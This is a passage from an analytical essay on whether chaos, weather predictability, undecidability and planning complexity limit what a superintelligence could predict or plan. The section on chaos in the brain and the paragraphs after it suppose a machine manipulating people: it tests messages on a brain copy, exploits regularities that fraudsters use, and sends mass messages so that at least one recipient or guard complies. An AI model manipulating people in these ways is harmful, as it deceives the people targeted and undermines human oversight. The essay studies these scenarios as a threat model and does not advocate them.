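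This weakens Guinn's broader conclusion that superintelligent machines might be only minimally better than people at predicting and planning. The experiments show that greater precision extends forecasts of an exact path only slightly. They do not show that people already forecast as well as the available data allow, or that most useful plans depend on exact paths. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to arguments of this kind, points out that the same reasoning could "prove" that humans cannot plan. People do plan successfully in a chaotic world, because much of it is regular enough to plan for.

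### Which systems are chaotic

The horizon formula applies only if a system is chaotic, and the evidence for this varies. Mathematicians can prove that certain equations are chaotic, but showing that a real system behaves like those equations is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the strict definition of a Lyapunov exponent involves infinitely small errors, while real errors always have some size. Researchers can fit an exponential curve to almost any growing error, so a good fit to noisy data is weak evidence of chaos.

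AI Impacts surveyed several kinds of system, and the strength of the evidence differed widely.

| System | Evidence for chaos |
|---|---|
| Fluids | Strong, because scientists understand the equations well |
| Road traffic | Some, mostly from models that treat traffic as a fluid |
| Food webs | Plausible for webs of many species, but hard to separate from the effects of a changing environment |
| Financial markets | Weak, because chaos and noise look alike when so many things affect prices |
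| Flow in the Earth's mantle | Possible, but errors would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow much |

The mantle example shows that a chaotic system can still be predictable over any period people care about. Whether chaos limits a plan depends on how the prediction horizon compares with the plan's length.

Markets are hard to predict even though nobody has shown that they are chaotic. Guinn listed stock market models among chaotic systems, but a chaotic model does not prove that the market it describes is chaotic. AI Impacts thought that traders' behaviour better explained the difficulty, since traders exploit any pattern they find until it disappears. If that is right, markets have no Lyapunov exponent from which to calculate a prediction horizon, and the limits on a superintelligence's predictions would depend on how other traders responded to it.

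### Chaos in the brain

The human brain is the most important disputed case, because a machine that could predict people exactly might be able to control them. In a scenario described by AI Impacts, a machine would copy someone's brain in software, test many messages on the copy, and then send the person whichever message had the best effect. If the brain is chaotic, however, the copy and the person would soon behave differently, and the tests would be a poor guide.

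There is good evidence that some parts of nervous systems can be chaotic. Equations based on experiments with a large squid nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. The fibre itself behaved in similar ways, although some of the experimental conditions were far from natural. In small groups of guinea pig neurons, uncertainty about the neurons' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

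Other experiments found that neural activity can switch between order and chaos. When researchers flashed a light slowly at salamander and human retinas, the response repeated with every flash. Above 9 flashes a second it repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell was normally chaotic but became regular when the animal recognised a smell.

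The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. Scientists disagree about whether ordinary EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the skull, show chaos or noise. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but seizures are not a normal state. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* describes recordings made inside the brains of twenty people, over 3 to 12 days each, as they talked, slept and used their devices. Their brain networks had stable states that predicted behaviour, and chaotic bursts occurred when behaviour changed. These results suggest that people may be predictable while they continue an activity and less predictable when they switch.

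A computational analysis in RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) suggests that chaos could also help the brain estimate probabilities. The result is theoretical and does not show how much of ordinary thought depends on chaos.

AI Impacts concluded that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second. That estimate depends on the copy's starting error as well as on how fast errors double. Suppose uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, as in a seizure, and the copy starts with an error one millionth of the size that would matter. The error would take about 20 doublings to reach that size, so the copy would stay accurate for 6 to 10 seconds. At the guinea pig neurons' rate, it would stay accurate for only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In either case, it would be impossible to forecast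 someone's chaotic brain activity exactly an hour ahead.

It's not clear how much of a person's behaviour this affects. Errors at the scale of atoms can change what someone does only if the brain amplifies them at every level, from molecules through neurons to whole networks. If activity at some level is not chaotic, small errors could average out there. Computers work this way, since each bit stays at 0 or 1 even though its atoms jiggle. AI Impacts did not know whether every part of the brain has such a level. It also knew of no evidence that human brains amplify quantum effects, though some other biological systems seem to.

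AI Impacts accepted that much human behaviour is predictable and gave three reasons why this is compatible with chaos. The relevant part of the brain may not be chaotic at the time. Even if it is, the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's position, which may work better than a detailed simulation because their brains are built in similar ways. AI Impacts described its arguments as a starting point for discussion and had not checked them against the most effective methods people already use to control one another.

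These limits apply to reproducing a particular person's future behavior, and they are less of an obstacle to building a machine that thinks like a person. Even two perfect copies of someone would start to behave differently, though both would still behave like that person. One reader who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that if chaos contributes anything useful to thought, a computer could probably get the same benefit from a random number generator. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it holds for everything the brain does.

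Manipulation doesn't require an exact copy either. Another reader pointed out that people already manipulate one another without being superintelligent. Fraudsters and advertisers rely on regularities, such as the tendency to trust a familiar voice or to act quickly when a deadline is close, without knowing what each neuron in their audience will do. A machine with data from millions of conversations could learn far more of these regularities and use them more skilfully.

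A superintelligence could also succeed despite failing often. Suppose a message persuades only one person in 100, and nobody can predict which one. If a machine sends it to 1,000 people who decide independently, it has a better than 99.99% chance of persuading at least one. A machine that needs help from any one of many people can therefore succeed without predicting what any individual will do. It is in a much weaker position if it needs a particular guard to react in a particular way on the first attempt.

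Chaos might offer some protection against lasting control. A third reader suggested that if chaotic changes in a person's mind gradually weaken a machine's influence, the machine would have to keep intervening to maintain it. A period without contact, such as a retreat in the countryside, might then be enough to end that influence. But it would not undo what the person had already done, such as giving away a password or sending money.

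## How far ahead the weather can be predicted

Weather forecasts are the best test of these limits, because forecasting centres predict the whole atmosphere every day and find out within two weeks how accurate they were. They have scored their forecasts in much the same way for decades. A common score compares the forecast pattern of highs and lows about five kilometres up with the actual pattern, after subtracting what is normal for the time of year. A perfect match scores 1 and a worthless forecast scores about 0. By convention, a forecast is considered useful if it scores at least 0.6.

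By this measure, the best forecasts are useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days thirty years earlier, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks improved even faster. The average error of five-day forecasts in 2016 was smaller than that of two-day forecasts in 1990.

The daily record also helps researchers estimate how much forecasts can still improve. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1982) compared forecasts for the same day that ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, had made at different times. Monday's forecast for Friday differs a little from Tuesday's, and the rate at which such differences grow shows how fast errors would grow even in a perfect model. Lorenz used this rate to set an upper bound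 on forecast skill and the actual errors to set a lower one. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, which is roughly what happened.

### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

In the simple chaotic systems of the last section, each extra decimal place of precision adds the same amount of time to a forecast, so the forecast can be extended slowly but without limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, argued that forecasts of the atmosphere have a finite limit, however small the starting error is.

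The physicist Tim Palmer (2024) explains the reasoning in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. A storm system a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, which contain small swirls of air. Errors in the position and strength of the storm system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the swirls faster still. Because the scales affect one another, an error in a swirl soon causes an error in its cloud, and eventually in the storm. Better instruments confine the starting error to smaller scales, but it spreads back to the larger ones very quickly.

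Palmer illustrates this with an imaginary forecaster who has perfect observations. The forecaster's computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 km wide and treats the air in each box as uniform, which is the only source of error. Suppose its forecasts are good for 7 days, and suppose errors at each newly included scale grow twice as fast as at the scale above. Each halving of the boxes then adds half as much time as the one before:

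7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

| Times the boxes have been halved | Width of a box | Time added by the last halving | Forecast range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 km | – | 7 days |
| 1 | 5 km | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 2 | 2.5 km | 1.75 days | 12.25 days |
| 3 | 1.25 km | 21 hours | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 10 m | 10 minutes | 13.99 days |
| Without end | 0 | – | 14 days |

Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so each halving takes about eight times as much computing. Ten halvings take about a billion times as much, and the tenth extends the forecast by only ten minutes. In this example, unlimited computing power could at most double the range of the forecast.

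This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, in which errors at small scales spread to large ones so quickly that the prediction horizon stays finite, however small the errors. The name comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. People often use it for any sensitivity to small errors, including that of a three-variable model Lorenz published in 1963. But that model has only one scale, so reducing the initial errors can extend its prediction horizon without limit.

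Whether the series converges depends on how much energy the small scales hold. E(k) is the energy at wavenumber k, and smaller swirls have higher wavenumbers. A swirl's turnover time is proportional to 1/√(k³E(k)) and roughly sets how fast errors grow at its scale. If E(k) falls off as k^(−5/3), the turnover time is proportional to k^(−2/3). Each halving of size then shortens it by 37%, and the total converges to 2.7 times the first term. If E(k) falls off as k^(−3), the turnover time is the same at every scale, so each halving adds the same amount and the horizon has no upper limit.

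The condition matters because large weather systems follow the steeper −3 law. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), Rotunno and Snyder noted that critics faulted Lorenz for emphasising the −5/3 law at scales where theory and observation favour −3. Rotunno and Snyder confirmed that the −5/3 law gives a finite limit on prediction and the −3 law does not. In the real atmosphere, the −5/3 law holds at scales below roughly a few hundred kilometres, so a finite limit would have to come from these smaller scales. When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody had proved that the standard equations of fluid motion have such a limit.

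### From two weeks to fifteen days

The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's argument and came from a simpler calculation. As Vonich and Hakim recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026), Jule Charney and colleagues reported in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Extrapolating from this gave a limit of about two weeks. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. By the same reasoning, halving the starting error would have added five days, so the two-week figure was not a fixed limit.

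Errors grew faster in later models. Lorenz (1975) put the doubling time at two to four days, in models that still left out most of the smallest scales.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the limit with far more detailed models. They used ECMWF's operational model, which had a 9 km grid, and started it on three days in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran ten forecasts whose starting conditions differed by about as much as the real uncertainty in the observations, then repeated this with differences one tenth as large. The forecasts became as different as they could get after 10 to 12 days with the realistic starting differences, and after 14 to 15 days with the smaller ones.

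One of the December forecasts illustrates the loss of predictability. Fifteen days after it began, the actual weather was severely cold in northern Europe and fairly normal in temperature across most of the United States. A forecast with one of the tiny changes had predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

The growth of the errors closely fitted an equation that Lorenz had proposed in an earlier form:

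dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a share of its maximum, and α is the growth rate of errors in large weather systems. The term β stands for new error that keeps arriving from small scales such as thunderstorms. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth as the error nears its maximum. Solving the equation for a forecast that starts with no error at all gives the time until the error reaches ε:

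T = ln[(αε + β) / (β(1 − ε))] / (α + β)

This time is finite whenever β is above zero. If β is zero, a forecast that starts with no error stays accurate for ever. The β term therefore represents Lorenz's argument in the equation.

Better measurements brought diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the starting error by 20% would add one day to useful forecasts, cutting it by half two days, and cutting it by 90% up to five. A 90% cut equals about 3.3 halvings, so it would have added 6.6 days if every halving added two. When they started the fitted equation from an error of one ten-billionth of the maximum, the result was almost the same as with the 90% cut. They thought any further improvement might add only hours or minutes.

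The limit is much shorter for small features. It was less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, less than 5 days for those below 400 km, and less than 10 days for those below 1,000 km. Lorenz's 1969 estimates followed the same pattern, from about an hour for individual clouds to a few weeks for the largest features.

Such experiments compare a model with itself, so they measure the atmosphere's limit only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues studied six starting dates and had enough computing power for only one pair of forecasts with a finer 3 km model, which gave similar results. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the methods, and members of the team replied in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Vonich and Hakim list other experiments of this type, which put the limit at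 about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can extend some skill to about 23 days, because the average keeps only the features on which the forecasts agree.

Small-scale errors may also matter less in practice than the theory suggests. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied groups of forecasts for two winter storms and found that most of the starting error was at the largest scales. Forecasts like these could improve a good deal before small-scale errors became the main problem.

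### A month of skill with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. Because GraphCast is a neural network, a computer can work backwards through it to calculate how each change in the starting conditions would affect the forecast's error.

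Vonich and Hakim used this to find better starting conditions after the fact. They ran a forecast from ERA5's estimate of the weather, compared it with what followed, and adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times, beginning with a two-day forecast and lengthening it by three days at a time.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Fitting the starting conditions to 14 days of weather cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the error fell by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the conditions to 32 days of weather and used more precise arithmetic. These forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimates of the current weather.

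This shows that starting conditions exist from which GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for about four weeks. They could not have been used to forecast those four weeks, because finding them required knowing the weather in advance. The longer fits used the weather up to day 32 and lost detectable skill on day 33, so nearly all of their skill was on days whose weather they had already used. The 14-day fits are closer to a real test, because they kept an advantage until about day 30, well past the weather they had used. But starting conditions that reproduce the weather up to day 14 contain much of the information in a fresh observation on that day, and an ordinary forecast made then would also have had skill for about two weeks.

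No method yet exists for finding such starting conditions in time to use them. Forecasters could add the average adjustment to every forecast in advance, but this reduced the error by only 1–2%. The rest of the benefit came from details specific to each day. GraphCast is also chaotic, and small differences between its forecasts double about once a day. At that rate, an error grows about a thousandfold in ten days and a millionfold in twenty, so a forecaster would have to find the right starting conditions very precisely.

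The adjusted conditions may not have been closer to the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim tested them in Pangu-Weather, a Huawei AI model with a very different design. The adjustments cut the error in four-day forecasts by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse. If they had only corrected errors in the starting conditions, both models should have improved about equally. Much of the improvement in GraphCast therefore probably came from offsetting that model's faults.

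However, the 21% figure may understate how much the adjustments corrected real mistakes. GraphCast starts from two moments six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather could use only one of them. Pangu-Weather also leaves out vertical air motion and rainfall, and its finer grid meant that Vonich and Hakim had to interpolate the data. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, which suggested that model faults hardly mattered, but the larger sample overturned that conclusion.

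Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation for the long forecasts is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least this long, and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly. But the fit could adjust roughly ten million numbers for each forecast, which gave it a lot of freedom to compensate for faults in the model. The fit was still not trivial, because the weather it had to match contained 64 times as many numbers. In their 2026 review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues write that calculating adjustments this way does not remove the limits that chaos imposes. The experiment casts doubt on the claim that no starting conditions could give a skilful forecast beyond two weeks, but it does not show how far ahead anyone could forecast without hindsight.

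### Models that lack the butterfly effect

AI weather models are also unreliable evidence about the limit because they seem to lack the butterfly effect. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig compared pairs of forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty. These differences grew very fast at first in a physics-based model, as Lorenz's argument implies, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather. Selz and Craig later found that the fast early growth was also missing in AI models with quite different designs, and traced some apparent exceptions to rounding errors in the computer chips.

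Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the gap to the training data. ERA5 leaves out most small-scale motion, and models usually learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. This coarse-graining in space and time removes the fast processes that make tiny errors grow quickly.

They tested this explanation on a simple set of equations with 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. They trained networks of identical design on different amounts of the data. Those that saw only the large variables, at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every time step had rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, and their errors in predicting the large variables were about seven times as big.

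The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separately trained networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, tiny errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew rapidly and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

Coarse-graining is probably not the only reason for this drop. A model with 1-hour steps has to run 24 times to forecast one day, and each run adds a little error. The model also develops unrealistic weather near the poles. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that its rapid error growth is the true butterfly effect, since even hourly ERA5 data leave out a lot. The experiment with simple equations is better evidence for their explanation, because they knew exactly what the data left out.

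They also trained models to work out past weather from present weather. This should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing wipe out small differences, and reversing the process makes small errors grow very quickly. Yet one model gave useful results 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. The system it had learned was evidently smoother and more reversible than the real atmosphere.

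Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts do not clearly solve the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them over five days in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. The paper concludes that the models still have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of small-scale errors. The evidence comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM, whose small-scale differences started more than ten times too small and remained too small. The other three started with small-scale differences already near their maximum, so the experiment could not show whether tiny ones would have grown fast enough.

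### What a forecast gains and loses by leaving out detail

An AI model can forecast the weather better when it is given less detail. A physics-based model needs detail because its programmers must otherwise write approximate rules for whatever it leaves out, such as the effect of clouds on the wind. An AI model can instead learn the average effect of small-scale processes from past weather, without tracking each one. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, this lets it avoid the rapid error growth that comes with the detail, and is a major reason why AI forecasts are so accurate.

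The success of AI forecasting also shows that an accepted limit on prediction may come partly from the method used. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast the weather well from past data alone, and a 1994 estimate put the data needed at about 10³⁰ years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would find a past day almost identical to today and predict the weather that followed it. Neural networks can learn general patterns from days that are only partly alike, and about 40 years of data turned out to be enough. A superintelligence might overturn other limits in the same way. The two-week limit could also come partly from the methods used to estimate it, since the main estimates rely on models that may exaggerate how strongly small errors affect large weather systems.

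Leaving out detail can also make forecasts worse, though. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes unlike anything in their training data. For Typhoon Saola in 2023, AI models predicted the storm's track fairly well for the first few days but got its strength wrong. A second, specialised model could recover much of the missing accuracy by estimating the strongest winds from the large-scale pattern around the storm, which gives clues to how strong they are likely to be. That pattern does not give the exact position of every gust and thunderstorm, so a planner who needed a particular street to stay dry on a particular afternoon three weeks away would still have to rely on the odds for the season.

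## What cannot be computed in time, or at all

Better data would not remove every obstacle to prediction. A forecaster who knew the exact position of every particle of air, and the exact laws of its motion, would still have to calculate what happens next. Laplace assumed that his imagined intelligence could do this, but did not ask how much calculation it would take. Mathematicians have since proved that no general method exists for answering some questions about the future, and many others seem to need far more calculation than anyone could do in time.

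### The halting argument

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary computer now called a Turing machine. It has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed list of rules. It can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, and its rules and starting tape fully determine what it will do.

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

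1. Suppose a program H can take any program and any input, and always report correctly whether that program will stop on that input.
2. Use H to build another program, C. When C receives the text of a program, it runs H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", C goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", C stops.
3. Now give C its own text. If H's answer is that C stops, C runs for ever. If H's answer is that C runs for ever, C stops.
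4. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Greater intelligence does not help, because the argument assumes nothing about how H works. The argument does allow H to succeed in individual cases. The physicist Cristopher Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, gave the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops only if it finds one. Nobody knew then whether it would stop. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem a few years later, so we now know it never will.

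The argument also applies only to whether a program *ever* stops. Anyone can find out whether it stops within a million steps by running it for that many.

### Physical systems that inherit the problem

Moore showed that a single particle bouncing among a finite number of curved mirrors can act as a Turing machine. The digits of the particle's starting position hold the contents of the tape. Mirrors that curve one way spread nearby paths apart, which brings distant digits forward, and mirrors that curve the other way push digits back. With the right arrangement of mirrors, the bounces carry out the machine's rules, and the particle enters a certain region exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether the particle will ever enter that region would solve the halting problem, so the question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every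 case.

This kind of unpredictability is stronger than chaos. In an ordinary chaotic system, a forecaster can look further ahead by measuring the starting position more precisely, and can often predict long-run frequencies even when individual outcomes are out of reach. In Moore's system, a forecaster who knows the starting position exactly still has no general method for predicting long-term behavior, and even the long-run averages can be impossible to compute.

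Fluids can behave in the same way, in theory. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, designed a steady flow in which a drifting particle enters a chosen region if and only if a given Turing machine stops with a given output. The fluid has no viscosity and fills a three-dimensional sphere whose geometry they distorted for the purpose. With viscosity, the same flow would slow down exponentially. The particle would then only ever travel a finite distance, so the machine would complete only a finite number of steps.

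Later constructions got round this. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025) found flows that viscosity does not slow, again in specially shaped spaces. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of mathematics that OpenAI's systems produced, describes a version for a viscous fluid in ordinary flat space. The fluid starts at rest and an outside force stirs it. But such a force is easy to find on paper, because a mathematician can choose the motion first and calculate the force that would produce it. Nobody has shown that a river or the atmosphere does anything similar.

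Some questions about materials are also undecidable. One concerns the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest energy state. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes a proof by Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf that no general method can determine, from a description of how a material's particles interact, whether it has such a gap. Physicists might still be able to work out the answer for a particular material, such as copper.

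### Finite and noisy systems

All these results rely on something infinite, such as a position with endless digits, an endless grid of particles or unlimited time. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that the results were profound but had no implications for humans. Moore found it "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite. Scientists do use infinite idealisations, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

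For noisy systems, mathematical results mostly support Wolpert. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) studied systems that receive a small random nudge at every step in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*. In a machine like Moore's, these nudges would scramble the distant digits that hold most of the tape. They proved that, for a broad class of systems confined to a limited region, almost any amount of noise makes the long-run statistics computable. Noise can therefore make it harder to predict the near future but easier to predict the long-run odds.

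In *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019) explain this in terms of memory, which they define as the most information a system can carry from one moment to the next. If a system's state is a number between 0 and 1, and noise blurs that number by one part in a million, the system has about a million distinguishable states, so its memory is about 20 bits. A computer with 20 bits of memory and no randomness must either stop or start repeating itself within about a million steps, so anyone can find out whether it will ever stop.

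Questions that would otherwise be unanswerable become answerable in principle when a system is finite, but many remain impossible to answer in practice. A computer with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to run through. Ordinary computers also resist noise, and people can keep adding memory to them, so noise does not make a world full of computers easy to predict.

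### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, described the practical version of the problem, which is that some processes are computationally irreducible. No method can find the outcome of such a process faster than running it step by step. A planet's orbit is not irreducible in this sense, because astronomers can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without following every day of its orbit.

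Adding a deadline to the halting argument shows that no predictor can correctly predict what every program will do faster than the program runs. Suppose H could always tell, in fewer than half a million steps, whether a program stops within a million steps. C could then run H and have enough steps left before the deadline to do the opposite of what H predicted, so H would be wrong again.

The limit applies to the number of steps, though, and a faster machine can take the same steps in less time. If each step of a natural process takes a second and a computer can simulate it in a microsecond, the computer can simulate a day of the process in under a tenth of a second. But a planner who wants to compare a billion possible actions may have to run a billion simulations, which would take almost three years.

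Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change together according to a simple rule. In the simplest family, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so the family has 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Some cellular automata are easy to predict. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A solid stretch of 1,001 black cells therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so 401 are left after 300 steps. Rule 110, by contrast, can act as a universal computer, so there is no general shortcut for finding out what it will do.

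Wolfram also conjectured that irreducibility is common in nature. The evidence is that scientists study many systems only by simulating them, but they may have missed shortcuts.

But forecasters rarely need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find simpler, coarse-grained versions of all 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol, and looked for a simpler rule that the symbols obeyed exactly. Running the original rule and then replacing the blocks had to give the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running the simpler rule.

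They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If a block of three cells counts as black only when all three are black, the blocks follow the simpler rule 128, and each step of it covers three steps of rule 146. A forecaster can then predict when each large black region will disappear, but not what the small patterns around it will look like.

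The result is weaker than it first appears. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible, so it may not be. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and its only predictable summary was the trivial fact that a certain pattern of five cells can never appear after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld did construct an irreducible system with a useful summary, but by pairing rule 110 with the predictable rule 128. They could not simplify 16 of the rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

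*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost every cellular automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale. That description may leave out what a planner needs to know.

Wolfram accepted in 1985 that simpler computations could answer some questions about irreducible systems. Nearly forty years later, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, he said that every such system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility" and that science mostly works within them. The two sides therefore agree that partial prediction is possible. It is still unclear how many of the questions that matter to a planner have shortcuts, but a superintelligence would probably find more shortcuts than people have found.

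### How hard planning is

A planner also has to find a good plan among all the possible ones. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n² or n³ | Finding the shortest route between two towns |
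| NP | A computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take much longer | Finding a number of a given length that divides a larger number exactly |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve the problem with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, however long it takes | Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal |
| Undecidable | No algorithm solves every case, even with unlimited time and memory | Deciding whether a program ever stops |

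P is contained in NP, and NP in PSPACE. A problem is "complete" for its class if it is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a quick method for one PSPACE-complete problem would give quick methods for every problem in PSPACE.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied one of the simplest kinds of planning. STRIPS, a planning language, describes the world as a list of true-or-false facts. Each action requires certain facts to hold and changes others. There is no chance, missing information or opponent. Even so, Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, note that the problem can be PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions.

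A plan can be extremely long because n facts, each true or false, can combine into 2ⁿ states, and the plan may have to pass through a large share of them. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves to transfer n discs from one peg to another. With 64 discs and one move per second, the shortest solution takes about 585 billion years. Yet a child can learn a simple rule that always gives the next correct move, so a plan can be easy to find even when it is too long to carry out.

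Missing information makes planning harder. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) analyzes problems in which each action leads to one of several states with known probabilities. If the planner always knows the current state, finding the best policy is in P. If the planner sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, because the best action can depend on everything the planner has seen. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible observation histories after 50 steps.

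Even the easier version is easy only if someone can list all the states. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, and each extra fact doubles the number.

Without a deadline, planning can become undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a plan, of any length, that would succeed with more than a given probability.

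These results describe the hardest problems of each kind, and typical problems can be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is at least as hard as anything in NP. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The task is even easier for a planner who accepts a longer tour. For ordinary distances, a method from 1976 quickly finds a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest one.

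According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several kinds of planning with missing information, no quick method is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best plan unless some widely held conjectures are false. A quick method might still do well on most problems, but nobody could guarantee in advance that it would do well on all of them. A superintelligence would need that guarantee to plan without error, but not to gain an advantage over people.

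### Physical ceilings and the game of chess

A superintelligence might try to overcome these difficulties with more computing power. In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much computing power physics allows. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, so the system can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely into energy would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. In 2002 Lloyd estimated that the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang.

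These ceilings are enormous, but an exhaustive search reaches them quickly. The table shows how many yes-or-no facts a world could have before a computer ran out of operations, if checking each possible state took just one operation.

| Computer | Operations | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 10¹⁸ operations a second, for a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 84 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, for a year | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 |
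| Observable universe, since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 398 |

A computer made from the entire universe could handle fewer than five times as many facts by exhaustive search as a supercomputer can. A superintelligence would therefore have to avoid exhaustive search, just as people do.

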